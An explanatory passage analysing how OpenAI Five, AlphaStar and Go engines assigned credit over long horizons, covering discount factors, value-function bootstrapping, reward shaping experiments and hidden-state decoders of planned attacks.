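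The agent therefore has to keep trying the attack until the value function's estimate becomes accurate. OpenAI Five sampled its actions from the policy's probabilities, and its objective included an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping those probabilities spread out. Without this kind of randomness, the agent could abandon a good plan after the first few matches and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

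In OpenAI's real system, thousands of matches ran at the same time, and each gradient step used between one and three million steps of play. A neural network also generalizes, so learning about one attack changes its estimates for similar ones. A 45-minute match contains about 79 segments, and under the labelling rule above, information about the result needs at least 79 rounds of updating to reach the opening. By early April 2019, OpenAI Five had gone through about 220,000 published versions, each 32 gradient steps after the last, which was enough for information to travel that far many times. The shaped rewards for gold and buildings also gave the value function many nearer events to learn from.

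The labels that developers give the data determine how fast information about later rewards moves back to earlier situations. Developers can instead label each situation with its current value estimate plus the same decaying sum of prediction errors that GAE uses. At λ = 0.95, this moves information back about 20 steps per round, so covering a whole match would take around 1,000 rounds. Schulman and colleagues noticed no difference in performance between this kind of label and one based on actual returns, although their robots' tasks lasted at most 20 seconds.

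The value function only has to learn that situations in which five heroes gather near a weak tower tend to lead to more reward. The agent can then choose actions that are rewarded 90 seconds later by preferring situations with higher estimates. It does not need to work out the steps between joining the attack and destroying the tower, though its network may represent them.

### What bootstrapping costs

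Bootstrapping avoids waiting for the outcome, but it also passes on errors. If V overrates situations with a large gold lead by one point, every action that produces such a lead gets one point too much credit, and the policy shifts towards those actions. Later segments may reveal the error, but the correction has to spread back through the match in the same way as the original estimate, and the policy keeps learning from the old values in the meantime.

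Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because more data averages out noise, while a biased estimate can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data. In their experiments, scoring actions by a single surprise (λ = 0) gave too much bias and poor performance. A simulated two-legged robot did best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99 and γ between 0.99 and 0.995. The robot acted every hundredth of a second, so those values of γ gave horizons of one to two seconds. The experiments show that a middle setting of λ works well, but they do not show whether it still works when V has to cover several minutes. OpenAI did not claim that its own settings were the best.

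A value function can also fit recent data too well. If V fits a batch so closely that every surprise is zero, the policy can't learn anything from that batch. Schulman and colleagues therefore updated the policy first, using the old value estimates, and then the value function.

Even with more training, V can give early credit for an action only if the action's effects show up in the information V receives. In OpenAI Five, the policy and the value function shared one recurrent network and received only what the team could observe. If the enemy secretly gathered for an ambush, the value estimate could stay level until the attack began and then drop sharply, and training would penalize the actions of the last few seconds for a mistake made a minute earlier.

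### How AlphaStar carried credit

During training, DeepMind gave AlphaStar's value function both players' observations but gave the policy only the agent's own. When an opponent started building an army the agent couldn't see, the value estimate could fall immediately, closer to the decisions that allowed it. Playing a match requires only the policy, so the agent had no access to hidden information when it played people.

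Vinyals and colleagues tested this by training agents against a fixed set of ten opponents, on one map and with one pairing of races. Agents won 82% of their games on average when the value function used the opponent's information during training, and 22% when it didn't. The reward, the policy's inputs and the set of opponents were the same in both cases. This suggests that the accuracy of the value function was a major limit on what AlphaStar could learn, at least in this simplified setting. Berner and colleagues called the technique a promising direction for Dota 2.

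AlphaStar also had to learn from old data. Its training system stored matches in a buffer and used them twice, so the policy that had played was usually a little older than the one being trained. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) had introduced a correction called V-trace. It multiplies each surprise by a capped ratio, the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that played. For a surprise several steps later, it also multiplies by the capped ratios of all the actions in between. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.1, later surprises keep only a fifth of their weight. After three such actions, they keep less than 1%.

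In StarCraft II, this correction discards too much. An agent can send a unit to many neighbouring points with nearly the same effect, so the current policy may give a low probability to the exact action in the data even though it plays in essentially the same way. Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept V-trace for the policy, calculating the ratios separately for different parts of an action, but used TD(λ) for the value function. TD(λ) trains the value function towards its current estimate plus a fading sum of later prediction errors. It does not correct for the age of the data, so the value estimates partly described older versions of the agent. Because AlphaStar's win-loss reward had no discount, λ alone set how quickly that sum faded.

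Vinyals and colleagues added a third method, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), to pass credit for good sequences over longer distances. It calculates a return Gᵁ for each step by working backwards:

Gᵁ(now) = r + Gᵁ(next) if the next action did at least as well as V predicted

Gᵁ(now) = r + V(next) otherwise

The policy then becomes more likely to repeat actions for which Gᵁ is higher than V. Suppose an agent builds an early second base when the value is 0. The value rises to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, then a blunder drops it to −0.2 and the agent loses. The ordinary undiscounted return for building the base would be −1. UPGO follows the actual game while it goes well, stops at the blunder and uses the estimate of 0.4 from just before it. Because 0.4 is higher than 0, the agent still becomes more likely to build the base. If it had kept playing well and won, Gᵁ would have been 1, and a single update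 would have credited the decision with the win.

The rule credits a success to actions taken many steps earlier, but it doesn't blame a mistake on the actions that came before it. This suits a game in which a plan often fails because of one poor action in a long sequence. However, the agent also gets credit for luck, such as when an opponent happens not to scout, as if it had played well.

In the same test against fixed opponents, agents trained with V-trace alone won 49% of their games. Adding TD(λ) for the value function raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. All three versions had the same undiscounted reward for winning, so the differences came from how well each method connected actions with results.

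### Go engines learn from finished games

The Go engines labelled positions with the results of finished games, an approach OpenAI had abandoned. These labels are noisier, but a single update carries the result of a game back to move 5, and errors in the value function V cannot distort it.

AlphaGo's first value network memorized the complete human games it was trained on. DeepMind reported a mean squared error of 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. When DeepMind instead trained the network on single positions, each from a separate game of self-play, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

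*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that a game of Go lasts about 200 moves, so 150,000 games would have supplied 30 million positions. DeepMind played 200 times as many so that each position came from a different game. OpenAI reduced the same risk by using each piece of data only about once.

Old data mattered less for AlphaGo because its training happened in stages. DeepMind finished training the policy network first, then had that fixed network play the games for the value network, so the labels always described the same player. AlphaGo Zero trained both at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how its policy learned to match the move probabilities from its search. The result of the game trained only the value estimate. The policy still depended on that estimate for consequences beyond the reach of the search, much as OpenAI Five depended on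 its own value estimate for consequences beyond the first few seconds.

### What a value function is guaranteed to represent

In theory, the value of a situation is the expected discounted return if the agent follows one particular policy from there on. Proofs that training can recover this value rely on strong assumptions. Espeholt and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on V-trace converges when a table holds a separate estimate for every situation, the rules of the environment stay fixed, and γ is below 1. Even then, the estimates can converge to the values of a policy other than the one being trained. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with probabilities of 50% and 50%, and the current policy chooses them with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If V-trace caps its ratios at 1, the estimates converge to the values of a policy that chooses the first action 83% of the time.

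The game agents did not meet these assumptions. A neural network uses the same parameters for all situations, so correcting one estimate changes others. The policies kept changing, and the two video games hid part of the situation from the agents. OpenAI Five also used one network for both the policy and the value function, and Schulman and colleagues described how to train such a network with a guarantee of convergence as an open question. The theory explains what the training aimed at, but the evidence that it came close enough has to come from the agents' performance.

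*Neural Networks for Chess* warns that AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win if the game continues under a particular policy, not simply who will win. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) explains that AlphaGo estimated the value under its own policy because nobody can calculate perfect play in Go. If a position can be won only by a precise sequence of 20 moves, and the policy never finds that sequence, the correct value under that policy is low.

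GAE compares an action with the policy's usual behaviour, assuming that the policy acts as usual afterwards. Building aircraft in StarCraft II therefore has a low advantage until the agent can use them. The agent has to learn the later steps of a long plan before the first step looks worthwhile. AlphaStar's imitation of human games helped because it gave the agent some skill at those later steps from the start.

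The opponents matter in the same way, since to a learning agent they are part of the environment. Suppose that in some situation OpenAI Five has a 50% chance of winning against its latest version, which it plays in 80% of training matches, and a 90% chance against an older version, which it plays in the rest. If nothing in the match so far reveals which opponent it faces, the correct estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. AlphaStar's main agents played half of their matches against past players chosen mostly for being hard to beat, which lowers the estimate for the same situation. Neither system played against people during reinforcement learning. A value function could therefore be exactly right about its training matches and still be wrong about a match against a human team using a strategy the agents had never faced.

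## Experiments that changed the horizon or the reward

A long discount horizon gives distant results weight in an agent's objective, but the agent still has to learn how to achieve them. Researchers can test whether it does by changing only the horizon or the reward and comparing how often the agents win. Repeating a ten-month run for each comparison was impractical for OpenAI, so most of its experiments used an eighth of Rerun's batch size (the amount of data behind each update) and covered about the first week of training. DeepMind also tested AlphaStar's components in a reduced setting.

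OpenAI measured most of its results in TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scores 0 and an agent rated 8.3 points above another wins about 80% of their games. Berner and colleagues trained four agents with identical settings and found that their ratings varied by about 2 points, so smaller differences between single runs mean little.

### Resuming one agent at longer horizons

In the most direct test of the discount horizon H, OpenAI took a skilled agent it had trained at H = 180 seconds and continued its training at several different horizons. It then measured how often each new agent beat the original. One version stayed at 180 seconds to show how much improvement came from extra training alone. Agents with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest that OpenAI tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains shrank toward the longest horizons.

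Berner and colleagues conclude that the training could assign credit accurately over long periods and learn actions that "maximize rewards 6-12 minutes into the future". The shared starting point makes this the best evidence that a longer horizon helped OpenAI Five. It is weaker evidence that the agents learned to plan 12 minutes ahead, because a longer horizon also increases the weight of much nearer rewards:

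| Delay of the reward | Weight at H = 3 minutes | Weight at H = 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 51% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 19% | 66% |
| 12 minutes | 2% | 37% |

An agent able to connect its actions only with results up to five minutes away could still win more often if H rose from 3 to 12 minutes, without learning anything about results 12 minutes away. The longer horizon would more than triple the weight of a victory five minutes away, which brings the objective closer to winning. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have had to measure something like the accuracy of the value function at each delay, but it reported only win rates.

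The shrinking gains are also hard to interpret because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. On the TrueSkill scale, gaining 8.3 points raises the win rate against the starting agent from 50% to 80%, but gaining another 8.3 raises it only to about 95%. Skill could therefore keep growing steadily while the win rate levels off.

Berner and colleagues describe their experiments on batch size and old data in a detailed appendix, but not this one. They don't say how long the resumed runs lasted or whether OpenAI repeated them. The starting agent was already skilled, so the experiment also gives no evidence about unskilled agents.

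### Rerun won with a shorter horizon

Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, although its horizon never exceeded 360 seconds and its opponent's was 840. It also used about a fifth of the computation. Berner and colleagues give the increase from 360 to 840 seconds as an example of a change that was "ultimately not important".

However, the two agents differed in much more than their horizons. OpenAI had kept training OpenAI Five's network through more than twenty changes to the game and to the network's inputs and architecture, a process it called surgery. Berner and colleagues found that a network trained this way levelled off at a lower skill than training from scratch could reach. OpenAI Five also moved to the last version of Dota 2 only 17 days before its run ended, while Rerun trained in that version from the start. Any of these differences could have given Rerun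 an advantage large enough to hide a benefit from the longer horizon.

Rerun's own history doesn't isolate the horizon either, because OpenAI changed three other settings during the run:

| Day of training | Change | TrueSkill when the change began |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Team spirit raised from 0.3 to 0.8 | 210 |
| 20 | Horizon H raised from 180 to 360 seconds | 232 |
| 33 | Entropy bonus cut to a tenth | 245 |
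| 42 | Learning rate cut to a tenth | 258 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's parameters. On day 42, Rerun was rated four points above the version that beat OG, which corresponds to a win rate of about 66%. A 98% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 20 points. If the ratings predict direct matches well, most of Rerun's lead appeared after the learning rate fell, which was three weeks after OpenAI raised the horizon. Continued training with the 360-second horizon may also have contributed.

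The resumed-training experiment and Rerun's victory are compatible. The experiment suggests that gains from longer horizons were already shrinking at around 6 to 12 minutes, and it did not test any horizon as long as 840 seconds (14 minutes). Rerun became stronger than the agent that beat the world champions without going beyond a six-minute horizon, but a longer horizon might still have helped. Berner and colleagues expected Rerun to keep improving, partly because its horizon and learning rate had not yet reached their planned final values. Resuming Rerun's training at both 360 and 840 seconds would have tested whether the longer horizon helped.

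### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI also trained a small agent with no shaped rewards, only a reward for the match result. It set H to one hour (γ = 0.99996), so a victory 45 minutes away kept about 47% of its weight. The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155. OpenAI's hand-scripted agent, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, was rated about 100 to 105. OpenAI's standard small runs, with shaped rewards and a horizon of 180 seconds, passed 175 and needed much less data.

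This result supports the account of bootstrapping in the previous section. The agent had no reward for gold or towers, so it could only learn about the middle of a match from the result at the end. Berner and colleagues watched its games and thought that it played less effectively at the start of matches but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. We would expect this pattern if information about the result reaches the opening last. The cause could also be simpler. Agents at this level may waste early advantages so often that the opening has little effect on who wins, which leaves them little to learn from it.

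The comparison changed both the reward and the horizon. It included no win-only agent at 180 seconds and no agent with shaped rewards at one hour, so we can't tell how much each change mattered. The win-only reward also made team spirit irrelevant, because every hero on a team receives the same reward for winning. The win-only agent therefore in effect trained with full team spirit from the beginning, which OpenAI's other experiments suggest slows early learning.

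An earlier experiment gave a similar result in one-against-one Dota 2, a simpler form of the game. OpenAI reported in its June 2018 post that an agent rewarded only for winning or losing reached a TrueSkill of 70, which it described as semi-professional level. Its best one-against-one agent, trained with shaped rewards, reached 90. The win-only agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled somewhat midway through training. The ratings of 70 and 155 are on different scales, since semi-professional level in one game is below the scripted agent's rating in the other.

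Both experiments suggest that the shaped rewards mainly saved time and data. Nobody has reported training a win-only Dota 2 agent at the scale of Rerun, so it is unclear whether such an agent would eventually catch up with agents trained on shaped rewards, or even overtake them because shaped rewards differ from the real goal.

### What the shaped reward missed

While debugging, OpenAI found by accident that setting 128 parameters to zero raised the win rate to about 55%, which is some evidence of such a difference.

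The 128 parameters came from an experiment with team spirit. OpenAI had chosen one of four team spirit values at random for each training match and had given the network a different set of 128 learned numbers for each value. After OpenAI stopped randomizing the value, the network received the same set in every match, so the numbers no longer carried any information about the match. The next layer multiplied them by its weights and added its own constants, so adjusting those constants could have had exactly the same effect as changing the 128 numbers. The network could therefore already represent the better agent, but training had not found it.

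A short calculation shows how the shaped reward could hide the improvement. Winning is worth 5 points to each hero and losing costs 5. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 55% therefore adds

(0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5) − 0 = 0.5 points

per hero and match. A hero receives 0.5 points for about 83 gold at the start of a match, or about 230 gold at minute 20, after the time factor. A slightly lower income relative to the opponents would be enough to cancel the reward for the extra wins, and discounting would make those wins count for even less in the middle of a match.

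Berner and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by continuing to train the original agent on wins alone. They also moved the 128 parameters in random directions, and every change made the agent worse. They don't know why setting the parameters to zero was different. The case is weak evidence about how much the shaped reward reduced OpenAI Five's overall skill.

### Team spirit and the Divine Rapier

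OpenAI tested team spirit in a set of small runs. The agent with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest up to a TrueSkill of about 125. Agents at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the agent at 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best later in training, but these runs ended too early to test this. The results fit OpenAI's reason for starting with a low team spirit and raising it later.

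OpenAI compared agents with and without the random lane assignments in the same way, and found that the lane penalty may have been unnecessary. Alternatively, the habit OpenAI wanted to correct may never have arisen in these runs.

Another accident involved the Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon. Unlike most items, it falls to the ground when the hero carrying it dies, and either team can pick it up. When OpenAI reproduced its training with all the final items included, the agents started to use the Rapier, and both their total reward and their TrueSkill fell. OpenAI repeated the run with the Rapier banned, and their TrueSkill kept improving.

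The original OpenAI Five had not run into this problem. OpenAI had added the Rapier in November 2018, after raising team spirit to 1. Berner and colleagues suggest that the item makes rewards more variable, which may have kept the value function from becoming reliable. This would explain why team spirit matters. If one hero drops the Rapier and a teammate picks it up, the rewards it helps earn go to the teammate instead. At low team spirit, this sharply changes both heroes' returns, but at a team spirit of 1 all five heroes share the rewards equally, so the transfer doesn't affect their returns.

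Unreliable estimates would also give poor feedback on every earlier decision that relied on them. However, the ban shows only that the Rapier caused the decline, not how. OpenAI did not measure the value function's errors or introduce the Rapier at different levels of team spirit, so the decline may have had another explanation, such as poor exploration of how to use the item.

### AlphaStar's comparisons

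DeepMind did not vary AlphaStar's discount, so its tests of the value function and of V-trace, TD(λ) and UPGO don't show how the weight of a distant result affects an agent. In the value function test, including the opponent's information raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%.

For these two tests, Vinyals and colleagues trained each agent against the first ten Protoss agents (Protoss is one of the game's three races) that DeepMind's league had produced to find weaknesses in other agents. These opponents did not learn, which avoided the complications of both sides changing at once but made the task narrower than real training. Each opponent may have had its own habits, which could be detected early from the opponent's observations that the value function received. The advantage of this extra information might therefore be smaller or larger against the several hundred players in the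 full league. Vinyals and colleagues give one win rate for each version, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs, although a gap of 60 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

Another comparison, which tested how much AlphaStar gained from human data, did change the reward and other parts of the objective. DeepMind trained each agent for at most 10 billion steps on one map, with Protoss on both sides, and rated it on an Elo scale where a 400-point gap corresponds to winning about 84% of games. A program that never acts was rated 0, and the weakest opponent built into StarCraft II was rated 418.

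| Version of AlphaStar | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from imitated play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow and pseudo-rewards for following them | 1,540 |

The agent that learned without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent, so an undiscounted reward for the result was not enough to learn the game in this amount of training. An agent that started from imitation and then learned from results alone was rated only 84 points higher than the purely imitating agent, enough to beat it in about 58% of games. Of the remaining changes, the penalty for unusual play brought by far the largest gain, at 380 points.

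This ordering suggests that much of AlphaStar's difficulty lay in exploration. The penalty keeps the agent close to strategies that people already know how to carry out, where a long plan has a fair chance of working and the value function can learn that it does, but it gives the agent no information about distant results. In the last row, the agent both received a human strategy as an input and earned pseudo-rewards for following it, so the 140 points can't all be attributed to the rewards.

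The contrast with OpenAI's win-only agent, which beat a scripted opponent without human data, is hard to interpret because the games, the opponents and the amounts of training were different. OpenAI's agent also had hand-written rules for buying items, while AlphaStar had to learn its build orders.

### Raising γ in other systems

Most other research on changing the discount factor γ concerns smaller tasks and much shorter horizons. In an early example, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network, which learns a value for each available action, on Atari video games. They shrank 1 − γ by 2% every 250,000 steps until γ reached 0.99, after 20 million steps. The horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100, or from 1.3 to 6.7 seconds at the usual 15 decisions per second. These are their average scores at 20 million steps and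 their scores at 50 million:

| Game | Fixed γ, 20 million steps | Rising γ, 20 million steps | Fixed γ, 50 million steps | Rising γ, 50 million steps | Rising γ and falling learning rate, 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q-bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
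| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |

Raising γ gradually helped most early on. In Q-bert, the advantage fell from 64% at 20 million steps to 8% at 50 million, so the main effect was faster learning. The Seaquest average at 20 million steps is misleading, because three of the five agents with rising γ did worse than every agent with a fixed γ, while the other two scored over 11,000. The best results at 50 million steps came from also lowering the learning rate. This is a reason for caution about Rerun, where OpenAI raised the horizon and later lowered the learning rate.

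When François-Lavet and colleagues raised γ beyond about 0.99, scores in Q-bert and Seaquest fell sharply and the value estimates became much too high. A deep Q-network trains its estimates towards the highest of several noisy values, which favors overestimates. OpenAI Five's training algorithm does not take this maximum, so the limit does not directly apply to it. OpenAI started its longer run at γ ≈ 0.9978, well above 0.99.

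Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, raised γ from 0.97 to 0.997 in an agent that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, which lengthened the horizon from about 2 to 22 seconds. Their training partly reset the network at regular intervals, and γ started low again after each reset. Over 26 games and 15 runs, this schedule did better than a fixed γ. However, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, ranks the rising γ seventh in importance among ten design choices behind the agent, below a larger network and more updates per observation.

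A low γ can also help for a statistical reason. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that bootstrapping with a reduced γ is equivalent to using the task's real, higher discount factor γₑ and penalizing large value estimates. The reduced version moves V(now) in proportion to

r + γV(next) − V(now)

Multiplying this by γₑ/γ gives

(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(next) − V(now) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(now)

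The first three terms are an ordinary update with the real discount factor and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly as γ gets smaller. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, the pull is about 4% of the current estimate. Adjusting the learning rate by γ/γₑ makes the two procedures identical.

Training with a discount factor γ below the real one stops a few unusual samples from producing extreme value estimates. Amit and colleagues tested this in 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each a four-by-four grid. When data were scarce, agents that used a γ below the real 0.99 estimated the real long-term values more accurately. The benefit was larger when the data covered the squares evenly and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the grid to another. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that, for agents that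 learn from a fixed set of data, a lower γ reduces the error from limited data but biases the agent towards short-term gains. The best γ is therefore below the real one when the data are scarce or cover the situations poorly.

These results suggest why OpenAI might start with a short horizon even if it cared only about the final result. Early value estimates are poor, and a short horizon limits the harm they do to learning. Still, the win-only agent learned from scratch with a one-hour horizon, so a short start is not strictly necessary in Dota 2. OpenAI did not report comparing its schedule with a long horizon from the beginning under the same rewards.

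The best horizon seems to depend on the rewards and on the noise in training, both of which changed over time in OpenAI Five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tested five values of γ for an agent that adjusts another algorithm's settings while it runs. With one way of scaling the rewards, the two highest values, 0.9998 and 1, were the most reliable on three of four problem sizes. With another way of adjusting the rewards, larger values tended to do worse, and γ = 0.99 scored best on a measure of learning over the whole run. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a higher γ worked better when the agent's actions contained a lot of random noise, and a lower γ when they contained little.

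*AdaGamma* (2026) lets the agent learn a different γ for each situation. An agent free to choose γ can make its predictions easy instead of useful. At γ = 0, for instance, the value function has to predict only the next reward. AdaGamma adds an objective that keeps the learned discounts consistent with the returns, and its reported results include better trade-offs between reward and cost in tasks with safety limits. This kind of discount might suit Dota 2, where some moments matter for only a few seconds and others for the rest of the match, but the tests did not include games that long.

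Researchers working on language models have recently lengthened the task instead of changing γ. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task only about once in a thousand attempts, so it almost never earns a reward for the final answer. *h1* (2025) trains models on short tasks first and then on longer ones, and proves in a simplified mathematical model that the data needed then grows polynomially with the number of steps instead of exponentially. The proof also shows that this schedule is equivalent to rewarding each step, which suggests why shaped rewards and gradual schedules can solve the same problem.

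Some other methods gradually raise the limit on how many turns an agent may take in a training episode. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) criticizes existing schedules because they depend only on how long training has run, not on how well the agent is doing. Under a discount, a late victory keeps some of its weight, while an agent that reaches its turn limit before finishing the task receives nothing.

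## What the agents' internal states predicted

A win rate doesn't show how far ahead an agent predicts events or whether it acts on its predictions, so researchers have looked for information about the future inside trained networks. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to read predictions out of the Dota 2 agent's memory. Other researchers, working with programs that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, have also changed the internal states to see whether the chosen moves changed too.

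### How the hidden-state decoders worked

Each hero in OpenAI Five has its own copy of the recurrent network. The network's memory, called its hidden state, is almost the only thing that can keep a hero's actions consistent over a long stretch of a match. Raiman and colleagues therefore expected it to contain information about future plans. A hidden-state decoder is a small neural network that uses this state to predict one thing about the rest of the match.

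Some decoders predicted events, such as the hero helping to destroy an enemy building, the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings, or the hero reaching a certain part of the map. Others predicted the rewards a hero would get from gold and kills, its final rank in wealth among its teammates, and the winner of the match.

Like the value function, the decoders had to learn from 34-second segments by bootstrapping. For events, the rule was

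label now = the larger of (1 if the event happens on the next step, otherwise 0) and γ × (label for the next step)

At the end of a segment, the labels used the decoder's prediction in place of the unseen future. If a tower falls 150 steps (20 seconds) after a given moment in the same segment, the label for that moment is 0.85. If no tower falls in the segment and the decoder outputs 0.6 at its end, the label for the beginning of the segment is about 0.45. For gold and kills, the labels summed the discounted rewards instead of taking the larger value.

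The decoders used γ = 1 − 1/900, which gives a discount horizon of two minutes. An event certain to happen in 30 seconds has a label of 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one in 90 seconds and 0.08 for one in five minutes. The output mixes how likely an event is with how soon it would come. For example, 0.47 could mean a certain attack in 90 seconds or a 60% chance of one in 30 seconds. Berner and colleagues warn against reading these outputs as probabilities. The prediction of the winner had no discount, so it did estimate a probability.

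OpenAI trained the building and wealth decoders without letting them change the agent, so any information they extracted from its hidden state came from the agent's observations or its training to play. The win predictor was an exception because it sent a very weak training signal back into the recurrent network, a leftover from earlier in the project. Some of the information it used may have been there because of that signal.

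### What the decoders could predict

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They used 4,000 other games to choose a cutoff for turning each output into a yes-or-no prediction. They measured recall, the share of real events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms.

The decoders' predictions of the team's own objectives reached their best level after about 10,000 versions of the network, while their predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. These version numbers match Rerun, which at version 10,000 had a TrueSkill rating below 210 and still used its initial discount horizon of 180 seconds. Rerun later gained about 50 more rating points, so most of its improvement at the highest levels of play came without better predictions of its own team's objectives.

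The decoders made correct predictions further in advance in versions that had trained for longer. Raiman and colleagues report that by the end of training, they could decode objectives from the hidden states 30 to 90 seconds before the team carried them out. That is 225 to 675 decisions, and much longer than the two seconds over which OpenAI trained the network's memory directly.

The two-minute discount restricted what the decoders could detect, so these figures do not put a limit on the agent's foresight. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, a decoder could not have flagged an event more than 83 seconds away, even a certain one. Raiman and colleagues do not give the cutoff they used. A decoder with a longer discount might have found information about objectives several minutes away, or none, so the experiment leaves open whether OpenAI Five foresaw specific events across its full 14-minute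 discount horizon.

### Two matches against OG

OpenAI also used the decoders to follow the two matches against OG. About five minutes into the first match, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the agent's predicted chance of winning dropped. At about minute 18, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered its own heroes in the middle lane, and the prediction rose to 95%.

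Both changes are sensible, but a single win by OpenAI Five cannot show whether 95% was the right probability. Testing that would mean checking, over many matches, whether teams given a 95% chance win about 95% of the time. Berner and colleagues say their training method gave the predictor "a degree of calibration and accuracy", but they do not report a measurement.

They also fed the recording of this match to successive versions of Rerun. Version 5,000 could already predict roughly which situations favored a win, and later versions came closer to OpenAI Five's predictions. Rerun had learned in a separate training run and chose none of the moves in the match. The agreement suggests that the win predictions depended mostly on the state of the game, which any strong agent would evaluate similarly.

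The predictions about buildings were more specific. In the first match, the decoders predicted that the team would attack the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later it was about to destroy them. By then, the decoders also predicted attacks on towers inside OG's base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later.

Each hero had its own prediction. Before some attacks, all five predictions rose and all five heroes took part. Before others, one or two predictions stayed low, and the recording shows those heroes busy elsewhere on the map.

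In the second match, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The team reached it 27 seconds later, and the decoders now also predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of OG's base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero arrived to defend, and the decoders stopped predicting a continued attack.

In a similar case from the first match, two heroes attacked a tower in the bottom lane, and the prediction that they would help destroy it rose. The prediction fell to zero when OG's heroes chased them away. Half a minute later, their team's computer-controlled units destroyed the tower anyway. The drop was still correct, because the decoder predicted whether the two heroes would help destroy the tower, not whether it would fall.

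### Choosing heroes by predicted win rate

Before a Dota 2 match, the two teams take turns choosing heroes. OpenAI Five had trained only with randomly chosen heroes, so it had not learned to make these choices. OpenAI used the win predictor to choose heroes instead of training another agent. In the first few frames, matches differ mainly in their lineups, so the prediction at that point estimates how strong one lineup is against the other.

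Seventeen heroes can form two teams of five in 4,900,896 ways, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the predicted chance of winning for each in advance. The drafting program then worked backwards from the finished lineups, assuming the opponents would always make the choice that was worst for OpenAI Five. Suppose each team has one choice left and the opponents choose last. If hero A leads to a 60% or an 80% chance of winning, depending on the opponents' reply, and hero B leads to 65% or 70%, the program picks B.

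In the draft for the first match against OG, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first hero choice. It rose again after the second and third choices and stayed the same after the last two, which the program rated as the best available. Before any choices, the program gave the Radiant team (whose base is at the bottom left) a 54% chance of winning if it chose first and 53% if it chose second. Dota 2 players also generally consider Radiant slightly stronger.

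Predictions of the winner made at the start of a match covered the longest time span, since the result may be 45 minutes away. They show that training had passed information about results back to the opening, as the method required. But a predictor can learn which lineups win more often by averaging over many matches, without representing how any one match will unfold.

The averages also come from matches in which OpenAI Five controlled both teams. For example, the program gave the hero Earthshaker a low value because OpenAI Five had trouble with the geometry of one of his abilities, but OG's players might have used him well. People and OpenAI Five also play Riki, one of OG's last choices, very differently, so the program's estimate of that choice may have been wrong for a human team.

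### Predicting an attack and planning one

Raiman and colleagues describe their results as evidence of planning, but a decoder could predict an attack even if the agent had not planned one. When five heroes gather near a weakly defended tower, an attack usually follows, and a decoder can learn this from the heroes' positions. Even if the agent chose each step only because it led to a situation with a slightly higher estimated value, training would still make the attack predictable a minute in advance.

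Decoders applied to OpenAI Five's internal state also predicted when the enemy would destroy one of OpenAI Five's own buildings. OpenAI Five did not intend those attacks, so successful prediction alone does not show intention. In self-play, the enemy is usually a copy of the same agent, so information about what the agent would do in the enemy's place may have helped. In one scene from the OG matches, a hero's predicted risk of dying rose sharply just before it escaped. The prediction indicated a possible death, which the hero acted to avoid.

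Some of the predictions may also have come from the decoders, which had several layers and could combine facts from the hidden state into predictions that the agent itself never made. Training the same decoders on the raw observations would have shown how much the hidden state added, but Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison. They show that later versions of the network gave better predictions, but they do not say which version played the 1,000 test games, so it is hard to tell whether the hidden states had become more informative or the play had become more orderly.

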